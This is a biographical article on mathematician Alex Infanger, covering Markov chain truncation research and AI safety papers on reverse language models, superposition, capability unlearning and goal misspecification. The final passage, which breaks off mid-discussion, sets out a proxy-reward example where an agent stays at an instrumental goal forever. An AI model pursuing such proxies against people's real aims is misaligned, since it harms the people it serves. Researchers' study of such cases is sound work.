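# Alex Infanger: from applied mathematics to AI safety research

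## Education and doctoral research on Markov chains, 2012 to 2022

Alex Infanger is a mathematician who works on AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. Infanger's best-known work is "Distillation Robustifies Unlearning" (NeurIPS 2025), a joint paper from the MATS research fellowship. The paper proposes a way to remove an unwanted capability from the weights of a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict which words come next. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. Infanger studied physics and then probability theory before working on this problem.

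### Physics at Santa Cruz, doctorate at Stanford

According to Infanger's long CV, Infanger took a first degree in physics, with a minor in mathematics, at the University of California, Santa Cruz, from 2012 to 2016. From 2013 Infanger also worked as a research assistant at the Santa Cruz Institute for Particle Physics, studying terrestrial gamma-ray flashes, which are bursts of gamma rays from thunderclouds. Physicists discovered them in 1994 with an instrument meant for cosmic gamma rays. The Santa Cruz group looked for them in data from RHESSI, a satellite used mainly to observe the Sun.

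Infanger's senior thesis, *The Existence of Terrestrial Gamma-Ray Flashes that Paralyze RHESSI*, was about flashes so bright that they overwhelm the detector. The instrument stops counting at the peak, so the data often contain only a few counts from the rise and a tail of scattered photons afterwards. The thesis won the university's Dean's and Chancellor's awards. The CV credits Infanger with discovering this new class of flash, but the discovery was published as a team's result. Infanger is one of about ten contributors to the conference abstract in which Smith, Buzbee and colleagues described the very bright flashes, and fourth of seven authors on the 2020 journal paper that described three unusual classes, starting with the paralyzing one. According to that paper, the scattered tail is a better guide to a flash's true brightness than the peak, because scattering evens out the effect of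 the original beam's unknown direction.

In an earlier journal paper, *The rarity of terrestrial gamma-ray flashes*, Smith, Buzbee and colleagues (2016) studied ordinary lightning, using over 2 million discharges that had occurred near the satellite. They aligned the gamma-ray arrival times with the radio pulse of each discharge and added the records together, which can reveal an average emission too faint to see in any single event. They concluded that flashes are rare, even allowing for any that came within 10 milliseconds of the pulse. In the summer of 2014, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Infanger studied whether such flashes could set off nuclear safety detectors on the ground. He concluded that they probably could not, because scattering in the atmosphere weakens them too much.

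Infanger entered Stanford's Institute for Computational and Mathematical Engineering in September 2016. During a summer internship as a quantitative analyst in 2017, Infanger tuned regression code for an investment portfolio based on machine learning. At Adobe the next summer, Infanger estimated a Markov model of Creative Cloud customers. Peter Glynn supervised Infanger's doctorate. His fields include simulation, queueing theory and computational probability, and he shared the John von Neumann Theory Prize in 2010. The institute gave Infanger its Teaching Assistant Award for 2020–2021. Infanger's thesis, *Truncation algorithms for Markov chains and processes* (2022), received an honorable mention for the Gene Golub Dissertation Award.

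### Why infinite chains must be cut down

A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. The length of a queue is a standard example, since whether it grows or shrinks next depends only on how long it is now. Under mild conditions, such a chain has a unique stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of time it spends in each state. If P(x, y) is the probability of stepping from x to y, the shares π solve the linear equations π(y) = Σ π(x)P(x, y), with one equation for each state y.

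Queue lengths and counts of molecules in a cell have no natural upper limit, so there may be infinitely many equations. Imperial College London's *New review* (2021) explains that in most cases of interest the system is infinite or too large to solve. The usual remedy is truncation, which keeps a manageable set of states, A, and drops the rest. Some transitions in the original chain lead out of A, to states that the smaller chain lacks. The standard fix, called augmentation, reroutes these transitions to states inside A. One then solves the smaller chain exactly and hopes that its stationary distribution resembles the true one.

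A simple example, not taken from the thesis, is a walker on 0, 1, 2, ... who at each step goes up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7, staying put when a step would lead below 0. In the long run the walker crosses from x to x + 1 as often as from x + 1 to x, so 0.3π(x) = 0.7π(x + 1), where π(x) is the long-run share of time spent at x. Each state therefore has 3/7 of the share of the state below it. Since the shares add up to 1 and 1 + 3/7 + (3/7)² + ... = 7/4, the share at 0 is 4/7, or about 0.571.

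Now keep only the states 0 to 3. The one troublesome transition is the step from 3 to 4.

If the walker instead stays at 3 whenever it would step to 4, the balance between neighboring states is unchanged. Only the sum changes, to 1 + 3/7 + 9/49 + 27/343 = 580/343, so the walker spends 343/580, or about 0.591, of its time at 0.

If the walker is sent to 0 instead, the jump from 3 to 0 crosses every boundary between neighbors and adds downward traffic at each one. The balance becomes 0.3π(x) = 0.7π(x + 1) + 0.3π(3). Temporarily setting π(3) to 1 and working downwards gives 3.33 for state 2, 8.78 for state 1 and 21.48 for state 0. These total 34.59, so the probability of state 0 is 21.48/34.59 = 0.621.

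| State | True share | Escaping step held at 3 | Escaping step sent to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | 0.591 | 0.621 |
| 1 | 0.245 | 0.253 | 0.254 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.109 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.047 | 0.029 |
| 4 and above | 0.034 | none | none |

Holding at 3 does better here because a real walker who wanders above 3 can only come back through 3. This rerouting therefore returns the walker to the right place, and the four shares keep their true proportions. Sending the walker to 0 skips the descent, which makes the share of state 0 too large and the share of state 3 too small. In general, the best rerouting puts the chain back wherever it would have re-entered A. But that depends on what happens in the discarded states, which the truncation was meant to avoid computing.

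With a larger kept set both errors shrink. For the states 0 to 7 the two answers are 0.572 and 0.574.

### When rerouting converges

Holding the chain at the last kept state can fail to give a good approximation, even when A is large. Infanger, Glynn and Liu (2022) give a short counterexample in *On Convergence of General Truncation-Augmentation Schemes for Approximating Stationary Distributions*. From an even state, the chain moves up one or falls to 0, with probability one half each. From an odd state, it always moves up one. In the long run, this chain spends one third of its time at 0. If it is cut off at an odd state n and held there whenever it would move higher, it can never leave n once it arrives. It then spends all its long-run time at n, so the estimate for state 0 is zero however large n is.

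Their main theorem gives a condition under which this cannot happen, whatever the rerouting. It needs a Lyapunov function, a function g that assigns every state a non-negative height, such that

(Pg)(x) ≤ g(x) − r(x) + b for every state x.

Here (Pg)(x) is the expected height one step after x, b is a constant, and r is a non-negative function that stays below any given level on only finitely many states. The chain therefore tends to fall when it is far out, and r determines how strongly. In the theorem, the states kept are all those up to height n, A = {x : g(x) ≤ n}. Every possible rerouting then gives an answer that converges to the right one as n grows.

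Because g is larger at every discarded state than at any kept state, redirecting an escaping step to a kept state can only lower g. The inequality that held for the original chain therefore also holds for the small one, so the average of r under the small chain's stationary distribution is at most b for every n. This prevents probability from moving to ever more distant states, as it did in the counterexample, and any limit of the approximations must be the original chain's only stationary distribution. For the counterexample itself, a suitable g is larger at each odd state than at the even state that follows it. No set of the form {g ≤ n} can then end at an odd state, which rules out the bad cutoffs.

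The illustrative walk does not need such care because it is stochastically monotone, meaning that a higher start makes a high next position more likely. For such chains, the plain sets {0, 1, ..., n} work with any rerouting. Gibson and Seneta proved this in 1987, and Infanger and colleagues recovered it as a special case of their theorem.

The paper also repairs a convergence result that Liu, the third author, had published in 2010. That result relied on a theorem in a 1998 book by Borovkov, which the three authors found to be false as stated. Their counterexample is a family of chains that return to 0 within two steps on average but make increasingly rare and long excursions, so no single rate of convergence holds for the whole family. They left open whether their own theorem still holds if the chain need only fall by a fixed amount per step outside a finite set, a weaker and more familiar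 condition. As an application, the thesis gives what Infanger believed to be the first proof that all reroutings converge for the toggle switch, a biological model in which two proteins each slow the other's production.

In a companion paper, *On Convergence of a Truncation Scheme for Approximating Stationary Distributions* (2022), Infanger and Glynn instead allow nearly any growing sequence of kept sets but restrict the rerouting. Every step that would leave the kept set goes to one fixed state, or to a random state drawn from one fixed distribution. Wolf had proved convergence in 1980 for rerouting to a fixed state in chains with countably many states. Infanger and Glynn extended the result to chains in continuous space and to continuous-time processes.

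Their argument uses regeneration, the fact that many chains have random moments at which they start afresh, independent of their past. During a cycle, the period between two such moments, the original chain and its truncated version can follow the same path until the original leaves A. As A grows, an exit within one cycle becomes less likely, and the truncated chain's averages over a cycle, which determine its stationary distribution, approach those of the original. Infanger and Glynn believed their continuous-time theorem was the first rigorous proof of its kind for jump processes whose rates have no upper limit.

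### An algorithm with error bounds

Both theorems concern convergence in the limit, and neither shows how far a computed value, such as 0.621, might be from the true one. Infanger and Glynn (2022) address this question in *A New Truncation Algorithm for Markov Chain Equilibrium Distributions*, using a method that does not reroute the original transition matrix.

Inside the kept set A they choose a smaller return set K and cut the chain's history into cycles, each running from one visit to K until the next. A known identity then gives the stationary distribution as a ratio:

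π(y) = (expected visits to y in one cycle) / (expected length of one cycle).

A computer cannot follow a cycle to its end if the cycle leaves A, so the algorithm counts each cycle only until it leaves. Both expectations then come from finite systems of linear equations. If K has several states, the algorithm must also estimate how often a cycle starts at each. It computes the probability of going from each state of K to each other without leaving A, rescales the rows of the resulting matrix so that each sums to 1, and uses the stationary distribution of that matrix. For an irreducible chain, the approximation converges as A grows whenever a unique stationary distribution exists.

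The error bounds come from the same ratio. Stopping early can only undercount, so the computed numerator and denominator are both lower bounds on the true values. Upper bounds require a limit on what the unfinished cycles would have added, which a Lyapunov function g supplies. If g falls by at least 1 per step on average outside K, then g(x) is at least the expected time to return to K from x. Dividing the smallest possible numerator by the largest possible denominator gives a lower bound on the true ratio, and dividing the largest numerator by the smallest denominator gives an upper bound. When K has several states, their weights are also uncertain, and the method takes the worst case over a set of candidate weights that Courtois and Semal had characterized in 1984.

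In the walk, suppose K is the state 0 alone and A is the states 0 to 3. Each cycle contains exactly one visit to 0, so the numerator of the ratio is 1. The expected length of a cycle, cut short at any exit from A, is 1.610, which gives an estimate of 1/1.610 = 0.621. This matches the earlier estimate because ending a cycle at the exit amounts to sending the walker to 0. With a single return state, then, only the interval around the estimate is new. To compute it, let g(x) = 5x, which is deliberately twice as large as necessary. A cycle reaches 4 with probability 0.014, and g(4) = 20, so the unfinished part adds at most 0.279 to the expected length. The true share at 0 must therefore lie between 1/1.890 and 1/1.610, or between 0.529 and 0.621. Enlarging A to the states 0 to 7 narrows the interval to between 0.568 and 0.574 with the same g.

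That tolerance for a poor g matters because the analyst has to find g, which Infanger and Glynn concede is often somewhat difficult. They argue that some such input is unavoidable. Two chains can have the same transition probabilities between states in A and spend almost no time outside A, yet return to it at different states, which can substantially change how probability is divided within A. Bounds that converge in general therefore require more than knowing that little probability lies outside A. Infanger and Glynn also show that a g that grows only polynomially can still give bounds that shrink exponentially, if the chain's true tail is that thin.

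They tested the method on a single-server queue and two versions of the toggle switch, comparing it with two other methods that also come with guarantees. One of these, repeated truncation and augmentation, solves the rerouted chain once for every state through which the original chain could re-enter A. The other finds its bounds by linear programming. On both toggle switches, the new method gave better approximations and tighter bounds in less time, except when the kept set was very small.

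Results for the queue were more mixed. The chain can re-enter through any state of A, so repeated augmentation was slow, but its approximation was slightly better than the new method's. Linear programming was fastest, but its error was close to the maximum possible, making it almost useless. The thesis abstract's claim of state-of-the-art performance on models from biology and queueing is fair for biology but a little generous for the queue.

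There are two reasons to treat the comparison with some caution. First, the timings exclude finding Lyapunov functions and the moment bounds that the competing methods need, and nobody tuned these inputs for either side. On the queue, a loose moment bound seems to have weakened the competing methods' results. Second, the "exact" answers used to measure errors also came from the new method, run on a much larger set, though the method's own bounds put the total error of those reference distributions below one part in a trillion, which reduces this concern.

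There is no detailed record of how student and supervisor divided the work, but the order of names on their papers gives some indication. Infanger is listed first on all three truncation papers, although alphabetical order, which is common in mathematics, would put Glynn first. The code for the experiments is also public under Infanger's account. Glynn is listed first on their joint papers about Poisson's equation.

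### Later papers from the doctoral work

Poisson's equation, in the theory of Markov chains, concerns sums that build up over time, such as the total waiting time in a queue. Let r(x) be the reward collected in state x and πr its long-run average. The equation asks for a function g with

g(x) − (Pg)(x) = r(x) − πr.

The difference g(x) − g(y) is how much more total reward a chain collects, on average, by starting at x instead of y. For the walk above, with the reward equal to the position, the solution is g(x) = 1.25x(x + 1), so starting at 4 yields 25 more on average than starting at 0. This solution increases with x. Glynn and Infanger (2022) proved in *Solutions of Poisson's Equation for Stochastically Monotone Markov Chains* that this holds for monotone chains with monotone rewards. The convergence paper with Liu relied on that theorem in its treatment of monotone chains.

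The equation's main use is to turn a sum of dependent terms into a martingale, a process whose expected next change is always zero and to which strong limit theorems apply. In *Solving Poisson's Equation*, Glynn and Infanger (2022) studied two ways of writing the solution, through regeneration cycles and as an infinite sum of expectations. From these they derived a central limit theorem, which gives the bell-curve spread of such sums, under weaker Lyapunov conditions than earlier work required. *Stochastic Systems* published the paper in December 2023. Later work on computable bounds for the same equation cites it, including *A Numerical Truncation Approximation with A Posteriori Error Bounds* (2024) and *Computable Bounds on the Solution to Poisson's Equation for General Harris Chains* (2025).

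The last paper in this line of research appeared in *Operations Research Letters* in March 2024, and Infanger summarizes it on a personal website. It extends truncation with guarantees from stationary distributions to a wider class of problems, those solved by considering what happens on the first step. One example is the expected time u(x) for the walker to reach 0 from x. After one step the walker is at x + 1 or x − 1, so u(x) = 1 + 0.3u(x + 1) + 0.7u(x − 1), which is again one equation for each of infinitely many states. The equations for this walk can be solved by hand (u(x) = 2.5x), but those for most chains cannot. The paper gives lower and upper bounds on the solution when the system is truncated, and applies them to two numerical examples.

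## The move to independent AI safety research, 2022 to 2024

### Reading groups, grants and a first paper

Infanger had been working in AI safety for more than a year when the last of the Markov chain papers appeared in March 2024. Infanger began by leading several reading groups in Boston for MIT AI Alignment, a campus group, from October to December 2022. They followed Sam Marks's modified version of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). Infanger notes on a personal website that the work was not affiliated with MIT. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, funded it through a program that let outside people choose some of the fund's grantees.

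The next funder was the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund concerned with global catastrophic risks. Zhang (2024), in *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, lists a $19,200 award to Infanger in May 2023, and Infanger's CV also dates the fund's support from that month. The award was a three-month stipend for learning AI safety research and PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, and for running an online course group for the organization Successif.

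The fund paid for study as well as research, to bring qualified people into the field. According to an earlier report from the fund, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), its managers often offered new grantees about 70% of what they could earn in industry. Competition was fairly stiff, with 159 approvals among 825 applications reported in *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). Its parent organization, EA Funds, has since closed the fund and replaced it with one devoted to transformative AI.

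In Infanger's first AI safety paper, *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors using Reverse Language Models* (2023), Pfau, Infanger, Abhay Sheshadri, Ayush Panda, Julian Michael and Curtis Huebner trained a language model on text in reverse order. They found that it could help identify inputs to which an ordinary model responds badly. Developers could then train the ordinary model to handle those inputs safely. According to Infanger's CV, Infanger initiated and co-led the project, and the paper earned a spotlight at SoLaR, a workshop at the NeurIPS machine learning conference. In *LEDOM* (2025), Yin, Cheng and colleagues trained much larger reverse models, with up to 7 billion parameters, and used them to check ordinary models' answers to mathematics problems.

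### Superposition and the toy model

Infanger's next paper, *The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024), appeared in October 2024 and worked out how a very simple neural network packs many pieces of information into a small space. Aditya Cowsik and Kfir Dolev were in Stanford's physics department, while Infanger gave "Independent" as an affiliation. The three declared equal contributions and listed their names alphabetically.

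The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers study a network's weights to work out what algorithm it has learned. A major obstacle is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. A feature is anything the network represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a particular kind of bug in computer code.

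For example, two features, A and B, can share one neuron. Each is either absent or present with a strength between 0 and 1. The network adds A to the neuron's value and subtracts B. To read A, it takes the neuron's value if that is positive and 0 otherwise. To read B, it flips the sign first and then does the same. When only one feature is present, both readings are correct. If A = 0.8 and B = 0.3 are present together, the neuron's value is 0.5, so the network reads A as 0.5 and B as 0. But if each feature is present in 4.5% of inputs, independently of the other, they coincide in only about one input in 500. Sharing therefore rarely causes errors when features are sparse, meaning rarely active.

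ReLU, the operation that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0, is also a standard part of sparse autoencoders, which were the most popular tool for undoing superposition when the paper appeared. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that maps the activity of one layer of a larger network to a longer list of candidate features, usually with a linear map followed by ReLU. Its training encourages most of the list to be 0 for any given input.

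Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic had studied this kind of decoding in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) credits that line of work with leading to sparse autoencoders for language models. Their toy network, in the form that Cowsik and colleagues used, is

f(x) = ReLU(W_out W_in x + b).

The input x is a list of n_s feature strengths. The matrix W_in compresses the list into n_d numbers, W_out expands these back to n_s numbers, and the bias b adds a constant to each output before the ReLU. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, and an active feature's strength is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the expected squared difference between input and output. In the original version, which *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) still uses as a test case, W_out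 is W_in transposed. Cowsik and colleagues train W_in and W_out as separate matrices.

Elhage and colleagues had explained superposition mostly through experiments. Their theory did not predict the size of the loss, and Cowsik and colleagues wanted one that did. With the ReLU, the loss drops steeply at first as n_d grows, whereas without it the loss falls only linearly. When features are very rare, the ReLU model loses nearly all of its loss while n_d is still a tiny fraction of n_s.

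### Why three numbers are enough

They looked at the product W = W_out W_in, whose entries give the effect of each input on each output. In one trained model with 512 features and p = 0.045, the diagonal entries were all close to 1.29 and the biases all close to −0.18, with a typical variation of 0.01. The other entries looked like noise around zero. Each output therefore receives its own feature, slightly amplified, plus a little of many other features.

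In models with only 128 features, the diagonal entries can still differ noticeably, especially when features are rare and the compression is severe. The differences generally shrink as the models grow. At 8,192 features, the total strength of the interference is almost the same at every output.

To see why this matters, write output i as

ReLU(a(x_i + ν_i) + b),

where a is the common diagonal entry, b is now the common bias, and ν_i is the interference from all the other features, divided by a. This interference is a sum of many independent terms. If no few of them dominate, the central limit theorem makes the sum approximately normal, whatever the individual weights are. Cowsik and colleagues checked this by comparing the cubes and squares of the weights in each row, and found that the approximation improves as models grow.

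A normal variable is determined by its mean and standard deviation, and the bias can absorb the mean, which leaves only a, b and the standard deviation σ. Two large networks with the same values for these three numbers have the same average loss, even if their weights are completely different. Studying the weights one at a time would therefore be a waste of effort for anyone trying to interpret such a network.

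To test the theory, Cowsik and colleagues built a set of weights by hand. They chose n_d columns of a Hadamard matrix, a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. To get entry (i, j) of the new W, they multiplied the entries in rows i and j of each chosen column and averaged the products. On the diagonal every product is 1, so the average is 1. Elsewhere the products largely cancel. A picture of the result for 256 features and 40 hidden numbers has intricate repeating patterns like those of a Persian rug, which gave the paper its title.

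The printed formula for the Hadamard matrix mistakenly combines the binary digits of the row and column numbers with "exclusive or", which would make every row equal to the first row or its negative. The construction works with the standard formula, which uses "and" instead.

After they tuned a and b numerically, the loss of the hand-built model closely matched that of trained models over a range of compression ratios. Equal loss alone would be weak evidence that the models work in the same way, since different methods can make equally large errors, but together with the measured regularity of the trained weights it is fairly convincing. A solution that treats features unequally could still be better, because the proof of optimality covers only symmetric solutions. Large networks ended up symmetric in training runs, but this has not been proved to hold in general.

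### The least possible noise

Training can set a and b freely, but compression puts a floor under σ:

σ² ≥ ((4p − 3p²)/12)(n_s/n_d − 1).

The first factor is the variance of a single input. The second comes from representing n_s features with only n_d numbers. If W is scaled so that every diagonal entry is 1, its eigenvalues add up to n_s, and at most n_d of them can be nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when n_d of them are equal and the rest are zero, so the squares of W's entries add up to at least n_s²/n_d.

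With n_s = 512 and n_d = 128, the squares must total at least 512²/128 = 2,048. The diagonal contributes 512, and the remaining 1,536, divided among 512 rows, comes to 3 per row, which is n_s/n_d − 1. With p = 0.045, the variance of an input is 0.0145, so σ² is at least 0.0435 and σ is at least about 0.21. The Persian rug weights reach this minimum exactly.

About 23 of the 512 features are active at any moment, with an average strength of 0.5. Against noise of 0.21, a feature with strength 0.9 stands out, but one with strength 0.1 does not. The 489 inactive features are a bigger problem. With no bias, noise would push about half of them above zero, producing about 245 false readings. With a = 1 and a bias of b = −0.42, twice the noise level, only about 11 would remain. But the bias would also subtract 0.42 from every active feature, and most of those weaker than 0.42 would disappear. The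 best a and b balance these errors.

Doubling n_d from 128 to 256 gives more space and reduces the noise, lowering the minimum σ to 0.12. Sparser features also reduce it, with a minimum σ of 0.07 when n_d is 128 and p is ten times smaller.

The same bound explains the early drop in loss. When the compression ratio r = n_d/n_s is close to zero, the noise is much larger than the signal, and the network can do little better than output zero every time. Its loss per feature is about p/3, because a feature is active with probability p and its squared strength averages 1/3 when active.

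Once r is much larger than p, though still small, σ² is roughly p/(3r). A suitable bias removes most of the false readings, so the remaining loss comes mainly from errors in the strengths of active features. This loss is of order pσ², or p²/r, up to logarithmic factors. For p = 0.001 and r = 0.1, p²/r is 0.00001, a hundredth of p. This improvement begins at a smaller hidden layer when features are rarer.

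### Can a different activation function do much better?

Cowsik and colleagues conclude in their abstract that sparse autoencoders can gain at most a constant factor in performance from replacing or supplementing ReLU with any operation that acts on each output separately or filters some outputs out. This limit would apply to several popular designs, such as gated autoencoders and those that keep only the k largest outputs.

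They argue that the noise destroys information. Even a decoder that also received a perfect list of the active features would have to estimate each strength from x_i + ν_i, and no function of that one number can separate the two parts. The squared error on an active feature is therefore at least a fixed multiple of σ². In the example with σ = 0.21, the best linear estimate would still have a typical error of 0.17, compared with 0.29 for guessing 0.5 every time.

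The proven result is slightly weaker than the one stated in the abstract. The lower bound for all these operations is of order p²/r, but the upper bound for ReLU is of order (p²/r) log(1/p), so the two match only up to logarithms, as stated in the body of the paper. The factor log(1/p) is about 7 for p = 0.001 and 14 for p = 0.000001.

This extra factor seems to be a real disadvantage of ReLU. To suppress noise, ReLU needs a negative bias, which also lowers the outputs of active features, and the necessary bias grows relative to the noise as features become rarer. A gate that sets small values to zero and leaves large ones unchanged avoids most of this problem, so its advantage over ReLU should grow slowly with sparsity. Even a constant factor could be useful, since halving an autoencoder's error would be a considerable improvement.

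The result also depends on the strong assumptions that the features are independent and interchangeable and that there are very many of them. In real data, features are often correlated, as Cowsik and colleagues acknowledge. The toy network also learns its own compression, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to discover features that a language model has already compressed. Experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues, which Cowsik and colleagues cite, offer some support, since the errors of different autoencoder designs scaled similarly and differed mainly by a constant factor.

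In the toy model, most of the remaining error is in how strong a feature is. This error matters less to a researcher who only wants to know which features are active than to one who puts the autoencoder's reconstruction back into the language model and needs the model to keep working normally.

The bound does not apply to decoders that work in several steps. If the compression matrix is known, compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, can recover sufficiently sparse data exactly by searching for the sparsest input that fits the compressed numbers. Cowsik and colleagues took this contrast as a reason to develop richer decoders rather than make further small changes to the activation function. A theorem in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) also supports this approach. If two networks store the same features in different arrangements,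 exact recovery makes their features match perfectly, provided the features are sparse enough and the compression matrices are well behaved.

Other recent work considers features that are not interchangeable. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies scientific data with symmetries, such as images that can be rotated. Ordinary autoencoders handle such data poorly, so the new design adds a separate component for how the symmetry changes a network's activity. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) considers concepts that form continuous shapes and so need more than one direction. Its toy data mix 48 objects of eight kinds, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. Autoencoders that keep only the k largest outputs best captured the spaces containing these shapes at an intermediate level of sparsity. Both results are consistent with the bound, which assumes independent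 features, but they suggest that matching an autoencoder's design to the structure of the data can help more than the symmetric model would indicate.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) raises the concern that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can seem to contain sparse, interpretable features even when their weights are random. One possible reason is that the input data are already in superposition, which multiplying by a weight matrix preserves. Finding sensible features with an autoencoder therefore doesn't necessarily show that the network learned anything from training.

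Cowsik and colleagues also left open how networks compute with features in superposition. If every reading of a feature is noisy, errors should build up from layer to layer. They suggested that networks might compute directly on the compressed information, use several layers to separate the features, perform only simple computations, or actively correct errors.

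## The MATS fellowship, collaborators and later position

Infanger was still an independent researcher when the superposition paper appeared in October 2024. In January 2025 Infanger joined ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a mentored research fellowship in AI safety in Berkeley, California. Infanger's work over the following months led to two papers, one with a MATS team on unlearning and one with two researchers at Stanford on misspecified goals.

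### The fellowship and Team Shard

MATS takes a new group of fellows twice a year. In its call for winter 2024–25, it offered ten weeks of research, from January 6 to March 14, 2025, with an optional four-month extension. Fellows received office space, housing, travel costs, computing resources and a $12,000 stipend. Each spent at least an hour a week with a mentor, and mentors' working styles varied a good deal. Since winter 2023–24, fellows have also had a research manager, who checks in with them weekly and reports to the mentor. MATS now describes the extension as lasting 6 to 12 months, and in recent rounds it has accepted about 80% of the fellows who applied.

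Infanger was in the seventh round of the fellowship, MATS 7.0. Turner and Cloud, Infanger's mentors, list that round beside a comment from Infanger on their recruitment page. Infanger's slides from later in 2025 include the line "MATS 7 Extension", which indicates that Infanger stayed on after the winter program.

Alex Turner and Alex Cloud mentor Team Shard, which is named after shard theory, an account of how human values form. Turner helped formulate that theory, proved theorems about when AI systems tend to seek power, and now works independently. Cloud earned a doctorate in statistics at North Carolina State University, applied reinforcement learning at Riot Games and Amazon, and now works on alignment at Anthropic. He was a fellow in the round before MATS 7.0 and became co-mentor when MATS 7.0 began, so Infanger's cohort was the first he helped lead.

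Team Shard looks for new techniques more than for improvements to existing ones. Its earlier work includes steering vectors, which change a language model's behavior by adding a fixed direction to its internal activity while it runs. The mentors describe the group as unusually hands-on. Their current page lists a weekly meeting of about 45 minutes between Turner and each fellow, a team lunch, and occasional meetings with Cloud. According to an earlier version, both mentors met each fellow weekly, and MATS's *Team Shard* lists more than two hours of individual meetings a week. Arrangements may have changed between rounds, and none of these descriptions is specifically about the winter of 2025.

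Infanger's comment is mostly about Cloud. Infanger writes that Cloud took Infanger's ideas seriously and taught Infanger to run experiments efficiently and write well. Infanger says the main gain from the fellowship was a more mature view of how research comes to have an impact, and calls working with Cloud "one of the great privileges of my research career". The page exists to attract applicants, and its mentors chose which comments to print, all of them favorable. The comment is good evidence of how Infanger regards Cloud, but it can't show what the fellowship was like for a typical fellow.

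### Who did what on the unlearning paper

The team mainly produced a method for removing capabilities from language models so that the capabilities are hard to restore. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) names Infanger among the core contributors. According to its appendix on contributions, all nine authors helped to develop the early ideas, and Infanger contributed significantly to the writing, the statement of the problem, and the interpretation and discussion of the results.

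Infanger also programmed a pilot of the oracle-matching experiment. The team took a model that had the unwanted capability, trained it to copy the outputs of an oracle model that had never seen the unwanted data, and then tested how quickly the capability came back. Leni Shor's entry also lists some early experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which Shor ran "with AI". Here "AI" refers to Alex Infanger, whose own entry in the appendix uses the same initials. Shor separately looked for evidence inside the networks that would explain the oracle-matching result, and explored formal definitions of the problem.

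Much of Infanger's share was thus conceptual. The appendix jokes that Infanger "embarked on a semantic odyssey" to understand what robust unlearning means. This was a real difficulty, because researchers in privacy use "unlearning" for removing the influence of particular training records, whereas Lee and colleagues wanted to remove an ability, wherever in the data it came from. The other seven authors had these roles, where WMDP is a benchmark of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction:

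| Author | Main contribution |
|---|---|
| Bruce W. Lee | Ran most of the reported experiments other than WMDP, plotted the figures and wrote most of the later sections |
| Addie Foote | Ran all the reported WMDP experiments and drew up the first arithmetic ones |
| Harish Kamath | Got the WMDP experiments working for the first time and tested schedules for adding noise |
| Jacob Goldman-Wetzler | Produced the first demonstration that distillation makes unlearning robust |
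| Bryce Woodworth | Managed the research, organized meetings and gave feedback on the text |
| Alex Cloud | Co-led the team and suggested both oracle matching and combining distillation with unlearning |
| Alex Turner | Co-led the team and helped to conceive the project |

At Turner's suggestion, the team first explored distillation in the context of gradient routing, a technique that Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and others had developed in the previous round. Gradient routing confines what a network learns from chosen data to a chosen region, which a developer can later delete.

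Cloud, Turner and Goldman-Wetzler therefore deserve most of the credit for the central idea, and Lee and Foote most of the credit for the published experiments. The contribution statement is the team's own account and doesn't measure each person's share, but it is specific enough to rule out calling the method Infanger's invention.

### A second project: means mistaken for ends

Infanger's collaborators at Stanford were Henrik Marklund, in computer science, and Benjamin Van Roy, a professor of electrical engineering. Van Roy works on reinforcement learning and alignment, and founded DeepMind's first research team in the United States. He also belongs to the institute where Infanger earned a doctorate, according to Stanford University's page *Benjamin Van Roy*. The two projects overlapped a little. Lee and colleagues thank Marklund for discussions, and the Stanford paper's acknowledgements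 include Cloud, Turner and Woodworth.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. She may like vegetables, in which case the assistant should cook more of them, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy, in which case it should look for healthier ice cream. An assistant that can't tell which is true may treat eating vegetables as an end when Alice wanted it only as a means.

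In reinforcement learning, a system learns to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Let r(s) be what a situation s is worth to a person in itself, and V(s) its value, which also counts everything that the best course of action would earn from there on, relative to the long-run average. A proxy reward conflates the two to degree β if, apart from a change of scale or a constant, it equals

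(1 − β) r(s) + β V(s), with β greater than 0 and at most 1.

Marklund and colleagues prove that even a small β can lead to the worst possible behavior. Their example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds with small probability ε at each step. It then reaches the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state.

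Any fixed way of acting turns this environment into a Markov chain, the subject of Infanger's thesis, and the chain's stationary distribution determines the average reward. For example, with ε = 0.01 and M = 20, an agent that always moves on needs 102 steps per round on average, 100 of them in the common state. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 per round, or 0.186 per step, which is the best possible average. An agent that stops at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

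Suppose the proxy is right everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it gives a reward of 0.2 instead of −1, only a hundredth of the reward at the terminal goal. Under the proxy, going round averages 20.2/102 = 0.198 per step and staying averages 0.2, so an agent that maximizes the proxy will stay forever.

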